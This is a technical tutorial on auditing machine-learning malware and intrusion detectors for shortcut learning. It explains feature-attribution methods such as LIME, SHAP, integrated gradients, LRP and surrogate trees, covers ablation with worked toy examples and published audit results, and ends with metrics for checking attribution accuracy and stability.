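# Auditing malware and intrusion detectors for shortcuts with feature attribution and ablation

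## What a shortcut audit looks for in a detector

Antivirus products and network monitors increasingly use machine learning to decide whether a program is malicious or a connection belongs to an attack. Developers train such a detector on examples labelled benign or malicious, then test it on examples kept out of training. The published scores are often close to perfect, but the detectors often do worse on real machines and networks. One possible reason is that the detector tells the two classes apart by an accident of data collection, such as the app store the malware came from or the laboratory machine that sent the attacks. A shortcut audit searches a trained detector for such accidents. Its two main tools are attribution, which scores how much each input feature contributed to the model's output, and ablation, which removes or neutralises features and measures the change in performance.

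### From a file or a connection to a score

A model computes with numbers, so the developer first turns each program or connection into a list of numbers, called features. For a Windows program, typical features are the sizes of the file's sections, the system functions it imports, the text strings inside it and short sequences of its bytes. For an Android app, developers usually combine the permissions listed in the app's manifest file with the system functions and web addresses that appear in its code. Most of these features are 1 if the app contains the item and 0 if it does not. Other malware detectors instead feed the file's raw bytes to a neural network, an approach called end-to-end learning.

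The usual unit of network traffic is the flow, which is one connection between two machines. A flow feature is a statistic computed over that connection, such as its duration or largest packet size. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu, 2026), for example, audited a benchmark of Internet-of-Things traffic with 81 usable features. Fifty-five describe how the flow behaved (volumes, packet sizes, gaps between packets, connection flags), twelve describe the application and protocol, two are port numbers, six identify the machines at either end, and six are timestamps. Some traffic classifiers instead use packet-byte features, which are the first bytes of the packets, each a number from 0 to 255. Packet headers contain addresses and ports, so these also become inputs unless the developer masks them.

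The model turns the list of features into a score. A linear model multiplies each feature *x*ⱼ by a weight *w*ⱼ and adds the products to a constant *b*, so the score is *s*(*x*) = *b* + Σ *w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ. A decision tree checks a series of features against thresholds, and a neural network passes many weighted sums through non-linear functions. If the score exceeds a chosen limit, the detector raises an alarm. Training adjusts the weights or thresholds until the scores fit the labels as well as possible. It does not distinguish a feature that describes an attack from one that merely occurred alongside the attacks in this dataset.

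### Shortcuts and artifacts

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring et al., 2020; USENIX Security Symposium 2022), a survey, gives a simple example. If a large fraction of the attacks in a dataset come from one region of the network, a model trained on that dataset may learn to detect the region's range of IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on a network, instead of general attack patterns. The concentration of attacks in one range is an artifact, a property of the data left by how it was collected or processed. The rule "flag this range" is a shortcut, a decision rule that separates the classes in a dataset through something unrelated to the security task.

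Suppose that 95% of the attacks and none of the benign traffic come from the range. The rule then catches 95% of attacks with no false alarms, both on the training data and on a test set made by holding out a random fifth of the same recordings. It misses every attack from an address outside the range.

A test set catches overfitting, because a rule that memorises the training examples fails on new ones. A shortcut still passes if the test set shares the pattern it relies on. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a toy problem in which a small neural network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the problem, based on shape, the number of white pixels (moons are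 smaller) or position. The network learned position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the layout changed.

For any two rules *h* and *r*, accuracies on test data drawn from a distribution *P* differ by at most *P*(*h*(*x*) ≠ *r*(*x*)), the probability that the rules disagree on an input. When training and test data share an artifact, the intended rule and the shortcut disagree on very few inputs, so their accuracies are close, and a larger test set of the same kind does not help. Lones (2021) similarly notes in *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* that if one device recorded both the training and the test data, a model can learn the quirks of the device, and the test set will not reveal it.

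### The objective comes first

Arp and colleagues note in an appendix that the same correlation can be a valid signal in one setting and an artifact in another, depending on what the detector is for. A company under attack from a known network may reasonably want a filter that blocks that network's IP range, but a detector that is supposed to recognise denial-of-service attacks on any network, from any machine, should not rely on the address. Similarly, the store that an Android app came from may help an analyst decide which apps to inspect first, but a detector sold as recognising malicious behaviour should not use it.

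The auditor has to write down the detector's objective before looking at any results, because an auditor who sees the important features first can justify nearly any of them. The objective should state what the detector should recognise, where it will run, and what may change between the laboratory and that place, such as the attacker's machine, the date or the mix of software. The auditor can then ask whether each feature would still separate the classes where the detector will run. Some features fail this test under almost every objective. For example, a calendar date that coincided with an attack in the laboratory is useless to a detector that will run next year.

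Arp and colleagues trace artifacts to two main sources. One is sampling bias, where the collected data differ from the data the detector will run on, as when benign and malicious apps come from different stores. The other is a confounder, an outside factor that happens to vary with the label. For example, the date is a confounder if an experimenter records benign traffic on Monday and attacks on Tuesday.

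### Three claims that need different evidence

Saying that a detector has a shortcut problem can mean that the data contain an artifact, that the model uses the artifact, or that the reported score depends on it. Auditors often establish only one of these but write as if they had shown all three.

An auditor can check the data for artifacts by counting, without a model. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, defines an attribute *A* as correlated with the label *Y* in the training data when *P*(*Y* = *y* | *A* = *a*) ≠ *P*(*Y* = *y*) for some label *y* and value *a*, meaning that knowing the attribute changes the odds of the label. *UNMASK* calls every such correlation spurious, or a data artifact. This is too broad for security data, since a real sign of an attack also satisfies the inequality, so the auditor must also judge whether the attribute is unrelated to the objective. *UNMASK*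 adds that a trained model may exploit only some of the correlated attributes. The same is true of security detectors, so artifacts found in the data are only possible shortcuts until the model is tested.

A high attribution for a feature is evidence that the model used it on the inputs tested, but deciding whether the feature is an artifact takes knowledge of the field. *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (Perasso, Lozza and colleagues, 2025) defines spurious features as those that are highly relevant to the model's decision but useless according to domain knowledge. It found that two end-to-end malware networks relied heavily on the empty space that a compiler leaves in a program file, at the expense of the code itself. The dataset was small, so the finding is better evidence about those two networks than about malware detectors in general.

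The auditor needs ablation to test whether a detector's score depends on particular features, and the two kinds of ablation measure different things. Test-time masking hides the features in the test data without changing the trained model, so a drop means that this model's score depended on them. Retraining ablation removes the features from both the training and test data and trains a new model on the rest. If the score drops, the remaining features could not make up for the loss. If it doesn't, they could, but the original model may still have used the removed features.

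In the benchmark that Roy and Minu audited, 677,429 of 680,865 attack flows (99.50%) came from a single machine, excluding one category of attack in which the attacker reroutes other devices' traffic. The experimenters had also recorded benign traffic and each type of attack in separate periods. Both patterns are plainly artifacts of how the data was collected. Roy and Minu trained four kinds of model on four selections of features and tested them on capture files (separate recordings of traffic) that were not used in training. They measured macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for attacks and for benign flows. The F1 score of a class combines recall, the share of its members that the detector finds, with precision, the share of the detector's calls for that class that are right. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over three random splits, in per cent.

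| Model | All features except timestamps (75) | Machine identifiers also removed (69) | Flow behaviour only (55) | Flow behaviour plus timestamps (61) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 88.36 ± 6.42 | 88.07 ± 6.50 | 92.58 ± 8.18 | 99.28 ± 0.42 |
| Random forest | 89.11 ± 6.49 | 89.09 ± 6.48 | 92.59 ± 8.18 | 97.37 ± 1.17 |
| Neural network | 88.66 ± 6.42 | 88.65 ± 6.43 | 92.55 ± 8.18 | 84.07 ± 13.03 |
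| Linear model | 89.86 ± 6.42 | 89.33 ± 6.45 | 90.62 ± 7.00 | 90.62 ± 7.00 |

The scores hardly changed when the models were retrained without the machine identifiers, although the 99.50% alone would have led an auditor to expect a collapse. This does not show that the original models ignored the addresses. The retrained models may have used port numbers or application details as proxy features, which carry nearly the same information as another feature and can replace it.

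Adding timestamps affected each type of model differently. Tree models can cut the calendar into intervals and treat each one separately, and their average scores rose by about five to seven points. The linear model gave the timestamps some weight (0.26 on average, against up to 5.92 for the strongest behavioural feature), but its score did not change. The neural network got worse, so using an artifact can evidently hurt a model. Its recall on denial-of-service attacks fell from 99.89% to 72.52% with a standard deviation of 47.57, which is consistent with two runs near 100% and one near 18%.

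The exact size of the gain for the tree models is uncertain because there were only three splits and the behaviour-only scores varied widely between them. The 99.28% result still shows that an artifact can survive a test on recordings the model has never seen, even under a split stricter than the usual random one. It survived here because the held-out attacks came from the same days as the training attacks.

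### How common the problem is in published work

The main figures on prevalence come from the survey by Arp and colleagues, who checked 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for ten pitfalls. The topics included malware detection, intrusion detection, finding vulnerabilities in source code and identifying the author of code. The papers appeared between 2011 and 2020, according to *Taking the Red Pill* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2023), a short summary for practitioners. The pitfall that concerns shortcuts was first called "false causality" and later "spurious correlations".

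Two reviewers from a pool of six researchers, all of whom had published on machine learning and security, read each paper independently. They then discussed it with a third reviewer present, who could settle disputes. Agreement before these discussions was 0.832 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and values above 0.8 are considered reliable. This figure covers the reviews as a whole, not just the judgements about spurious correlations.

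*Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024) reports spurious correlations in six of the 30 papers surveyed (20%). Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90%, and the gap is a little odd because sampling bias is a main source of artifacts. Part of the explanation is probably that reviewers can often identify a biased sample from a paper's description of its data, whereas finding a spurious correlation requires somebody to examine how the model decides. Spurious correlations were one of three pitfalls whose presence more often remained unclear, which the survey attributes to the lack of any attempt to explain the models' decisions. The reviewers also counted a pitfall only where the text, data or code made it clear.

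The 20% is therefore best read as a minimum for these 30 papers. It is not an estimate for the whole field, because the papers were chosen for prominence and variety of subject rather than at random. Arp and colleagues also ran separate experiments on published systems from four fields, and found models that relied on artifacts in Android malware detection, vulnerability discovery and code authorship. These findings cover work up to 2020, but the two later audits, of malware networks in 2025 and Internet-of-Things traffic in 2026, found artifacts of the same general kind.

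### The order of work

An audit starts from the written objective. The auditor then computes attributions for the trained model, over many inputs and for both classes, because a single explained alarm may be atypical. Before anyone interprets the attributions, the auditor checks that they are accurate and that a second run gives similar ones, since experts can find a plausible story for almost any ranking of features, including a wrong one.

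The auditor waits until then to compare the top features with the objective and with what is known about how the data was assembled, and to list suspect features. Counting how often each suspect feature occurs in each class shows whether an artifact is behind it. Ablating these features, singly and in groups, shows how much the score depends on them. The auditor reports the objective, the attribution method and its checks, the suspect features, and every ablation with its spread over repeated runs, including ablations that changed nothing. A reader who sees only the large drops cannot tell how many features the auditor tried before finding them.

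## Computing attributions with LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and surrogate trees

A positive attribution means that the feature raised the explained input's score, and a negative one means that it lowered the score. Common methods define a feature's contribution differently, so two of them can rank the same features differently without either being wrong.

A very small malware detector makes the differences visible. It has three features, each 1 or 0. Feature *p* is 1 if the program file is packed, meaning that its author compressed or encrypted the code so that it unpacks only when it runs. Feature *e* is 1 if the file has high entropy, meaning that its bytes look random, and *s* is 1 if it contains a suspicious string. The score is

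*f* = 0.6*p* + 0.3*pe* + 0.1*s*

The sample being explained has all three properties, (1, 1, 1), and scores 1.0. The reference input has none of them, (0, 0, 0), and scores 0. The middle term adds 0.3 only when the file is both packed and high in entropy. Nearly all the difference between the methods' attributions comes from how they divide that 0.3 between *p* and *e*.

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as one feature changes. At the sample, the gradient is 0.6 + 0.3*e* = 0.9 for *p*, 0.3*p* = 0.3 for *e* and 0.1 for *s*. These add up to 1.3, more than the whole score, because the gradient counts the shared 0.3 in full for both *p* and *e*.

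The gradient can also be zero for a feature that affects the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example *f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although the score depends only on *x*. Detectors whose output flattens out near 1 have the same problem on their most confident alarms.

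### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the detector's behaviour around one sample. LIME first rewrites the sample as a list of parts that are present or absent, such as the words of a text or the permissions of an app. It then makes *N* perturbed copies, each time drawing at random how many of the present parts to keep and which ones. The detector scores every copy. LIME gives each copy *z* a weight π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance from the original sample and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. Finally it looks for the linear model *g* that minimises

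Σ π(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

using at most *K* features, so that a person can read the result. In practice LIME picks the *K* features with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero, and then fits their weights by ordinary weighted least squares. Those weights are the attributions.

The toy detector has only eight possible copies. Suppose each appears once and *D*² is the number of features switched off. If σ is very large, all copies count equally and the fit is −0.075 + 0.75*p* + 0.15*e* + 0.10*s*. With σ = 1 it becomes −0.16 + 0.82*p* + 0.22*e* + 0.10*s*, and as σ shrinks towards zero the weights approach the gradient's 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. Two LIME runs with different kernel widths therefore measure slightly different things. The fits for very large σ and σ = 1 also give scores of 0.925 and 0.978 at the sample, where the detector's score is 1.0.

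A linear model may fit badly even close to the sample. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the error of the fit on the perturbed copies can be measured and shown to the user, and an auditor should report it. Some behaviour also cannot be explained by the chosen parts. In their example, no patch of a picture can explain why an image model calls sepia-toned pictures "retro". Similarly, the strings in a file could not explain a malware detector that reacts to the file's total size.

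"Why Should I Trust You?", the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, includes a small shortcut audit. The audited classifier distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Removing the message headers left another artifact in place, the names of prolific posters, which the classifier also used.

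### Shapley values, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to features under the name SHAP. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's output when only the features in the set *S* are known and the others are missing. With *M* features in all, the attribution of feature *i* is

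φᵢ = Σ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The bracket is what feature *i* adds to that set. The factor in front makes the whole sum equal to the average of what *i* adds over all orders in which the features could arrive.

In the toy detector, a missing feature takes its reference value of 0. Packing adds 0.6 if it arrives before high entropy and 0.9 if it arrives after. Each happens in half of the orders, so *p* gets the average, 0.75. High entropy adds nothing if it arrives before packing and 0.3 if it arrives after, so *e* gets 0.15. The string always adds 0.10. The three attributions sum to 1.0, which equals the difference between the sample's score and the reference's.

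Lundberg and Lee show that the Shapley value is the only additive attribution with three properties. *Local accuracy* means that the attributions plus a base value equal the model's output. *Missingness* means that a feature absent from the sample gets zero. *Consistency* means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution does not fall. The attribution is unique only for a given way of representing missing features, which the theorem does not specify. In SHAP, *v*(*S*) is the model's expected output given the known features. Implementations often approximate it by filling in the missing features from background samples as if features were independent, which strongly affects the attributions when features are correlated.

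The formula needs the model's output for every subset of features. The 81 usable features in the Internet-of-Things benchmark that Roy and Minu audited have about 2.4 × 10²⁴ subsets. KernelSHAP gets round this by sampling subsets and running a weighted linear regression, as LIME does, but with the weight

π(*z*) = (*M* − 1) / [C(*M*, |*z*|) × |*z*| × (*M* − |*z*|)]

where |*z*| is the number of features left on and C(*M*, |*z*|) is the number of ways to choose them. The weight is infinite for the copy with everything on and the copy with everything off, which forces the fit to pass through both of those scores. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression then returns the Shapley values. For the toy detector the other six copies all get a weight of 1/3, and the fit gives 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. If the regression uses only some of the subsets, the answer is an estimate.

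*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) presents TreeSHAP, an algorithm that computes exact Shapley values for decision trees and their ensembles in polynomial time, without sampling. It can do this because the value in a leaf depends only on the features tested on the path to it. A leaf eight tests deep involves at most eight features, however many the dataset has. For an ensemble that adds up its trees' outputs, the attributions are the sums of the individual trees' attributions. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) warns that TreeSHAP can give credit to a feature the model does not use if that feature is correlated with one the model does use.

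### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients repair the plain gradient by measuring it all the way from the reference input *x*′ to the sample *x*. Sundararajan and colleagues define the attribution of feature *i* as

φᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the reference to the sample. For the toy detector, all three features equal α along this line. The gradient for *p* is 0.6 + 0.3α, which averages 0.75, and the gradient for *e* is 0.3α, which averages 0.15. The string's attribution is again 0.10. The attributions always sum to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), a property called completeness.

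A computer approximates the integral with an average over *m* points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the right total, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise checking the sum and adding points if it is too far from that total. For the toy detector, their formula gives a total of 1.015 with 20 points and 1.3 with one point, the same as the gradient.

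Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree here, but not always. For *f* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂), with the reference at (0, 0) and the sample at (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to *x*₁ because it is the smaller value along the whole line from the reference to the sample. Shapley values give each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, say that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

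Security features are often binary, but integrated gradients also uses the values in between, so the line from the reference to the sample passes through files that are half packed. Suppose that the middle term were 0.3*p*²*e* instead of 0.3*pe*. The detector would give the same score as before to all eight possible files, and the Shapley values would not change, but integrated gradients would now give *p* 0.80 and *e* 0.10. Its attributions depend partly on how the network behaves at values that no real file has and that did not appear in training. Shapley values have a related weakness, because they depend on the detector's scores for mixtures of the sample and the reference, which may not resemble anything in the training data.

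### Layer-wise relevance propagation and LEMNA

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output of a neural network and passes the score backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the features. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the total to stay the same in every layer:

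*f*(*x*) = Σ *R*(output layer) = … = Σ *R*(input layer)

where *R* is the share of the score, called relevance, that a unit holds. The conservation rule allows many ways of dividing the score, so LRP also needs a rule for splitting it. The basic one divides a unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each fed into it. If input *i* sends *z*ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ to unit *j*, and *z*ⱼ is the sum of everything sent plus the unit's constant *b*ⱼ, then input *i* receives (*z*ᵢⱼ/*z*ⱼ) × *R*ⱼ. This blows up when *z*ⱼ is close to zero, so a common variant, ε-LRP, adds a small number ε to the size of the denominator.

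Applying LRP to the toy detector requires building it as a network. A hidden unit *h* = max(0, *p* + *e* − 1) equals *pe* for every possible file, so the output can be written as 0.6*p* + 0.3*h* + 0.1*s*. At the sample, *h* has a relevance of 0.3 to pass back. Its inputs *p* and *e* each contribute 1, its constant is −1 and the total is 1, so *p* and *e* each receive the full 0.3. The final attributions are 0.9 for *p*, 0.3 for *e* and 0.1 for *s*. They break the conservation rule because the constant receives −0.3. Bach and colleagues note that this remainder can be spread over the inputs, and spreading it equally over *p* and *e* again gives 0.75 for *p* and 0.15 for *e*.

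Another network gives the same eight scores with the hidden unit *h*′ = max(0, *p* − *e*) and the output 0.9*p* − 0.3*h*′ + 0.1*s*. At the sample, *h*′ is zero and passes no relevance back, so ε-LRP assigns 0.9 to *p*, 0.1 to *s* and 0 to *e*. The two networks differ on fractional inputs, but Sundararajan and colleagues construct a pair that agree on every input and still get different LRP attributions. If the LRP ranking changes after an auditor retrains a detector, the auditor therefore can't be sure that the detector's decisions have changed.

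LEMNA is a later method designed for security models. Like LIME it scores perturbed copies, but it fits a weighted mixture of *K* linear models, which Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, write as

*f*(*x*) = Σ πⱼ (βⱼ · *x* + εⱼ)

with πⱼ the weight of model *j*, βⱼ its coefficients and εⱼ random noise. The mixture can follow a curved boundary between the classes where one straight line can't. LEMNA then reads the attributions off the linear model that fits best near the sample. It also limits how much the coefficients of neighbouring features may differ. This suits program code, where adjacent bytes belong together, but the order of an app's permissions means nothing. At its strictest the limit would give *p*, *e* and *s* in the toy detector the same weight, so for features in arbitrary order it has to be loose.

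### Attributions and the effect of removing a feature

Setting *p* to 0 lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.1, a fall of 0.9, because the shared term disappears as well. Packing's attribution of 0.75 is therefore not the amount the score would fall without packing.

| Method or change | *p* | *e* | *s* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| LIME, σ = 1 | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 1.14 |
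| LIME, all copies weighted equally | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Shapley values | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| LRP, network with *h* | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| Fall in score when the feature alone is set to 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.30 |

The last row matches the gradient only because this formula is linear in each feature separately. An attribution that sums to the score has to divide joint effects between features, whereas removing a feature removes every joint effect that involves it. The drops in the last row can't be added up, because removing *p* and *e* together lowers the score by 0.9, no more than removing *p* alone.

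Even the fall in score describes only one sample, whereas the drop in performance under test-time masking depends on how many samples in the whole test set cross the alarm threshold. If the detector raises an alarm above 0.5, hiding *p* cancels the alarm on this sample, but hiding *e* or *s* does not. Attributions are even less informative about ablation with retraining, because the new model could use high entropy as a proxy for packing. Attributions therefore don't predict the result of an ablation.

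### Access to the model, the reference input and the number of perturbations

The auditor's access to the detector limits the choice of method. Gradients, integrated gradients and LRP need the network's weights. Integrated gradients also need a model whose output changes smoothly, which rules out decision trees. TreeSHAP needs access to the trees. LIME, KernelSHAP and LEMNA need only the outputs, so they also work on a detector that runs as a remote service. Warnecke and colleagues note that methods without access to the weights have to approximate the model and may lose information, but that the network is usually available in stand-alone security systems.

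Some services return only "malicious" or "benign". LIME and KernelSHAP still run on these labels, but the attributions are coarser. With an alarm limit of 0.5, the toy detector raises an alarm for packed files and no others, so Shapley values computed on the alarm are 1 for *p* and 0 for the other two features. These values are correct for the alarm, but they hide the influence of *e* and *s* on the score, which would matter if the vendor later moved the limit. An auditor who has the score should record whether it is a probability or the raw number that the model converts to a probability, since the attributions differ.

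The choice of reference input can change the ranking of features, because an attribution explains the difference between the sample's score and the reference's. If the reference for the toy detector is a packed but harmless file, (1, 0, 0), the score to explain is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. Shapley values and integrated gradients then assign 0.3 to *e*, 0.1 to *s* and 0 to *p*. Packing drops from the top of the ranking to the bottom, although the model is the same. Any other artifact that the sample and the reference share also gets zero attribution, even if the model relies on it.

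An auditor who suspects that a detector recognises the app store the malware came from can compute two sets of attributions, the first using typical benign apps from another store as the reference and the second using benign apps from the same store as the malware. Features that identify the store should lose most of their attribution in the second set.

An all-zero reference hides evidence that comes from a feature being absent. For example, an unpacked file with high entropy and no suspicious string, (0, 1, 0), scores 0. Measured against (0, 0, 0), all its attributions are zero, so they don't explain why the detector classifies it as harmless. Measured against (1, 1, 1), *p* gets −0.9 and *s* gets −0.1, so the attributions attribute the harmless score mainly to the file not being packed. LIME has the same limitation as the all-zero reference because it only switches off parts that are present.

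Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that scores close to zero and carries no signal, such as a black picture for an image model. Security data often has no obvious equivalent. A detector might well score a flow with zero duration and no bytes as a port scan, so the auditor should check the reference's score before using it. For networks that read raw bytes, if the reference is all zeros, any byte that is zero in the file gets no attribution. Compilers often fill empty space with zeros, so this reference could hide the reliance on empty space that Perasso and colleagues found.

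SHAP usually averages over a set of background samples instead of using a single reference. For a linear model with independent features, this gives φⱼ = *w*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ − *E*[*x*ⱼ]), where *E*[*x*ⱼ] is the feature's average in the background. If 40% of background apps request a permission with weight 0.5, the permission's attribution is +0.3 for an app that requests it and −0.2 for an app that doesn't. The choice of background set affects attributions just as the choice of a single reference does, so the auditor should say which samples it contains.

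Using more perturbed copies makes the estimate more precise but takes longer. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies and explained a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a 2016 laptop, while explaining one from an image network took about ten minutes. The random error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of copies, so halving the error takes four times as many copies. A practical rule is to double the number until the top features and their order stop changing. If that is too slow, the auditor can switch related features on and off as a group, such as all the bytes of one file section, which gives a coarser explanation.

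### From single samples to a ranking for each class

The usual way to get an overall ranking of features is to explain many samples and average the size of each feature's attribution, ignoring its sign. Pekár, Plný and Hynek (2026), in *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning*, describe this mean absolute SHAP value as the way to turn explanations of single predictions into a picture of the whole model. For a shortcut audit it is better to compute it separately for each class *c*:

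*I*ⱼ(*c*) = (1/*n*) Σ |φⱼ(*x*)|

where the sum runs over the *n* samples of class *c*. Pooling the classes lets the larger one decide the ranking. Suppose that 90% of flows are benign, and that one feature has an average attribution of 0.5 on attacks but only 0.01 on benign flows. Its pooled average is 0.059. A feature with 0.07 in both classes would rank above it, although the first feature dominates every decision about attacks.

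Averaging absolute attributions discards their direction, so the auditor should also report the signed average for each class, which shows whether a feature pushes the detector toward or away from an alarm. A feature that decides the result for 2% of the malware and has no effect on the rest gets a small average, but counting how often each feature ranks in a sample's top ten reveals it. Confident alarms have larger attributions, so they weigh more in the average unless the auditor first divides each sample's attributions by their total magnitude. If there are several attack types, each needs its own ranking, because an artifact may affect only one of them.

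Someone still has to read individual explanations, and picking them by hand can introduce bias. Ribeiro and colleagues' SP-LIME procedure selects a small set of samples whose explanations together cover the important features with little repetition.

### Trustee and what a tree adds to a ranking

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, object to LIME and SHAP for this purpose, arguing that explanations of single decisions can mislead, depending on which samples the analyst looks at. Explaining every test sample answers part of the objection. It doesn't answer all of it, because a ranking still doesn't say how the features work together. Their own tool, Trustee, trains a surrogate instead. A surrogate is a simple model that imitates the audited one, here a small decision tree. Trustee needs only the model's predictions and a dataset, preferably the training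 data, and it works in two nested loops:

1. Replace the labels in the dataset with the audited model's own outputs.
2. Draw a random sample of *M* items, split it into a training and a test part, and train a decision tree on the training part.
3. Find the test items on which the tree and the model disagree, and add them to the dataset again with the model's output as the label. Later samples are then more likely to contain the cases that trees get wrong.
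4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 *N* times and keep the tree with the highest fidelity, the one whose outputs match the model's best.
5. Prune this tree to its top *k* branches, ranked by how many items each branch classifies.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 *S* times, and return the pruned tree that agrees most often, on average, with the other pruned trees.

Jacobs and colleagues suggest starting with *S* = 10, *N* = 50, *M* = 30% of the dataset and *k* = 10, which means training 500 trees. They measure fidelity by comparing the tree's predictions with the model's, using the F1 score for classification and R², the share of variation explained, when the model outputs a number. The true labels are not used after step 1, so a tree that copies the model's mistakes is a better surrogate than one that corrects them.

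The researchers' own tests give fairly modest support for these design choices. The corrections in step 3 made the largest tree about 20% smaller and raised its fidelity by two or three percentage points, but did not help trees that were already small. Pruning to the top *k* branches did about as well as a standard pruning method, and its main advantage is that the user sets the number of branches directly. The outer loop is better justified. When the researchers ran the tool 50 times without it, most of the trees had high agreement with the others, but agreement fell to about 80% for a few, so an auditor relying on a single run might have gotten one of these unusual trees.

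A tree shows the thresholds, the combinations of features and the share of the data that each rule decides, all of which a ranking leaves out. Suppose the toy detector raises an alarm only above 0.8, so that it flags exactly the files that are packed and have high entropy. The Shapley values of the score are still 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, which makes high entropy look barely more important than the suspicious string. A tree trained on the alarms splits on *p*, then on *e*, and never on *s*, which shows the auditor that both properties are necessary and that the string never changes the outcome. If such a tree reproduces nearly all of a complex model's decisions with two or three features, Jacobs and colleagues regard that as a strong sign of a shortcut, though they accept that it can also mean the task was easy and needed no machine learning.

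A rare attack may occupy a branch with very few items, so pruning by the number of items with *k* = 10 can remove that branch and the artifact in it. The sampling in step 2 also assumes roughly balanced classes. An auditor interested in a rare attack should balance the data first or raise *k*.

High fidelity is also limited evidence of how the model works, because fidelity measures only how well the tree's outputs match the model's. If every packed file in a dataset has high entropy and no other file does, a tree that splits only on *e* will match the toy detector's alarms perfectly at either limit, although *p* contributes most of the score. The tree shows that a simple rule can reproduce the model's decisions on this data, but testing whether the model itself follows that rule requires ablation.

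## Checking that the attributions are accurate and repeatable

Attribution software ranks features even when the ranking is mostly noise, so an auditor should test the ranking before using it. An inaccurate ranking adds features the detector hardly uses to the suspect list and leaves out features it relies on. If the ranking changes from run to run, so does the suspect list. In 2019, Warnecke and colleagues proposed several measurements for testing attributions on security models, and later evaluations have reused or adapted them.

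### What to measure

Descriptive accuracy measures how fast the detector's score falls as the auditor removes the features that the attribution ranks highest. For a sample *x* that the detector assigned to class *c*,

DAₖ(*x*) = *f*(*x* with its *k* highest-ranked features set to 0)

where *f* is the score for class *c*. A good ranking starts with the features the detector relied on, so the score drops steeply. The usual summary is the area under the curve as *k* grows. Despite the name, a lower value is better.

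Sparsity measures how concentrated the attributions are on a few features. The auditor scales the attributions to lie between −1 and 1 and plots the share that lies within *r* of zero, for *r* from 0 to 1. A large area under this curve means that most attributions are close to zero. For one malicious Android app, 14 features had a scaled attribution above 0.2 under LRP, while 2,048 did under LEMNA, too many to check by hand. A sparse attribution can still be wrong, because the few features it highlights may not affect the detector's output.

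Completeness here means that the method produces a usable explanation for every possible input. The typical failure is an explanation that assigns zero to every feature. Integrated gradients has a different property, also called completeness, which concerns the sum of the attributions.

Stability compares the top *k* features from two runs of the same method on the same sample. If the two lists are *T*₁ and *T*₂, their overlap is

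|*T*₁ ∩ *T*₂| / *k*

which is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. The same formula compares two different methods. Many papers use the Jaccard index instead, which divides by the number of features that appear in either list. It equals overlap / (2 − overlap), so it gives lower figures for the same lists. Two top-five lists that share four features have an overlap of 0.8 and a Jaccard index of 0.67. The number of features also matters, because two random top-ten lists have an expected overlap of 10/*d* when there are *d* features. That is 0.07 for 135 features but 0.5 for 20.

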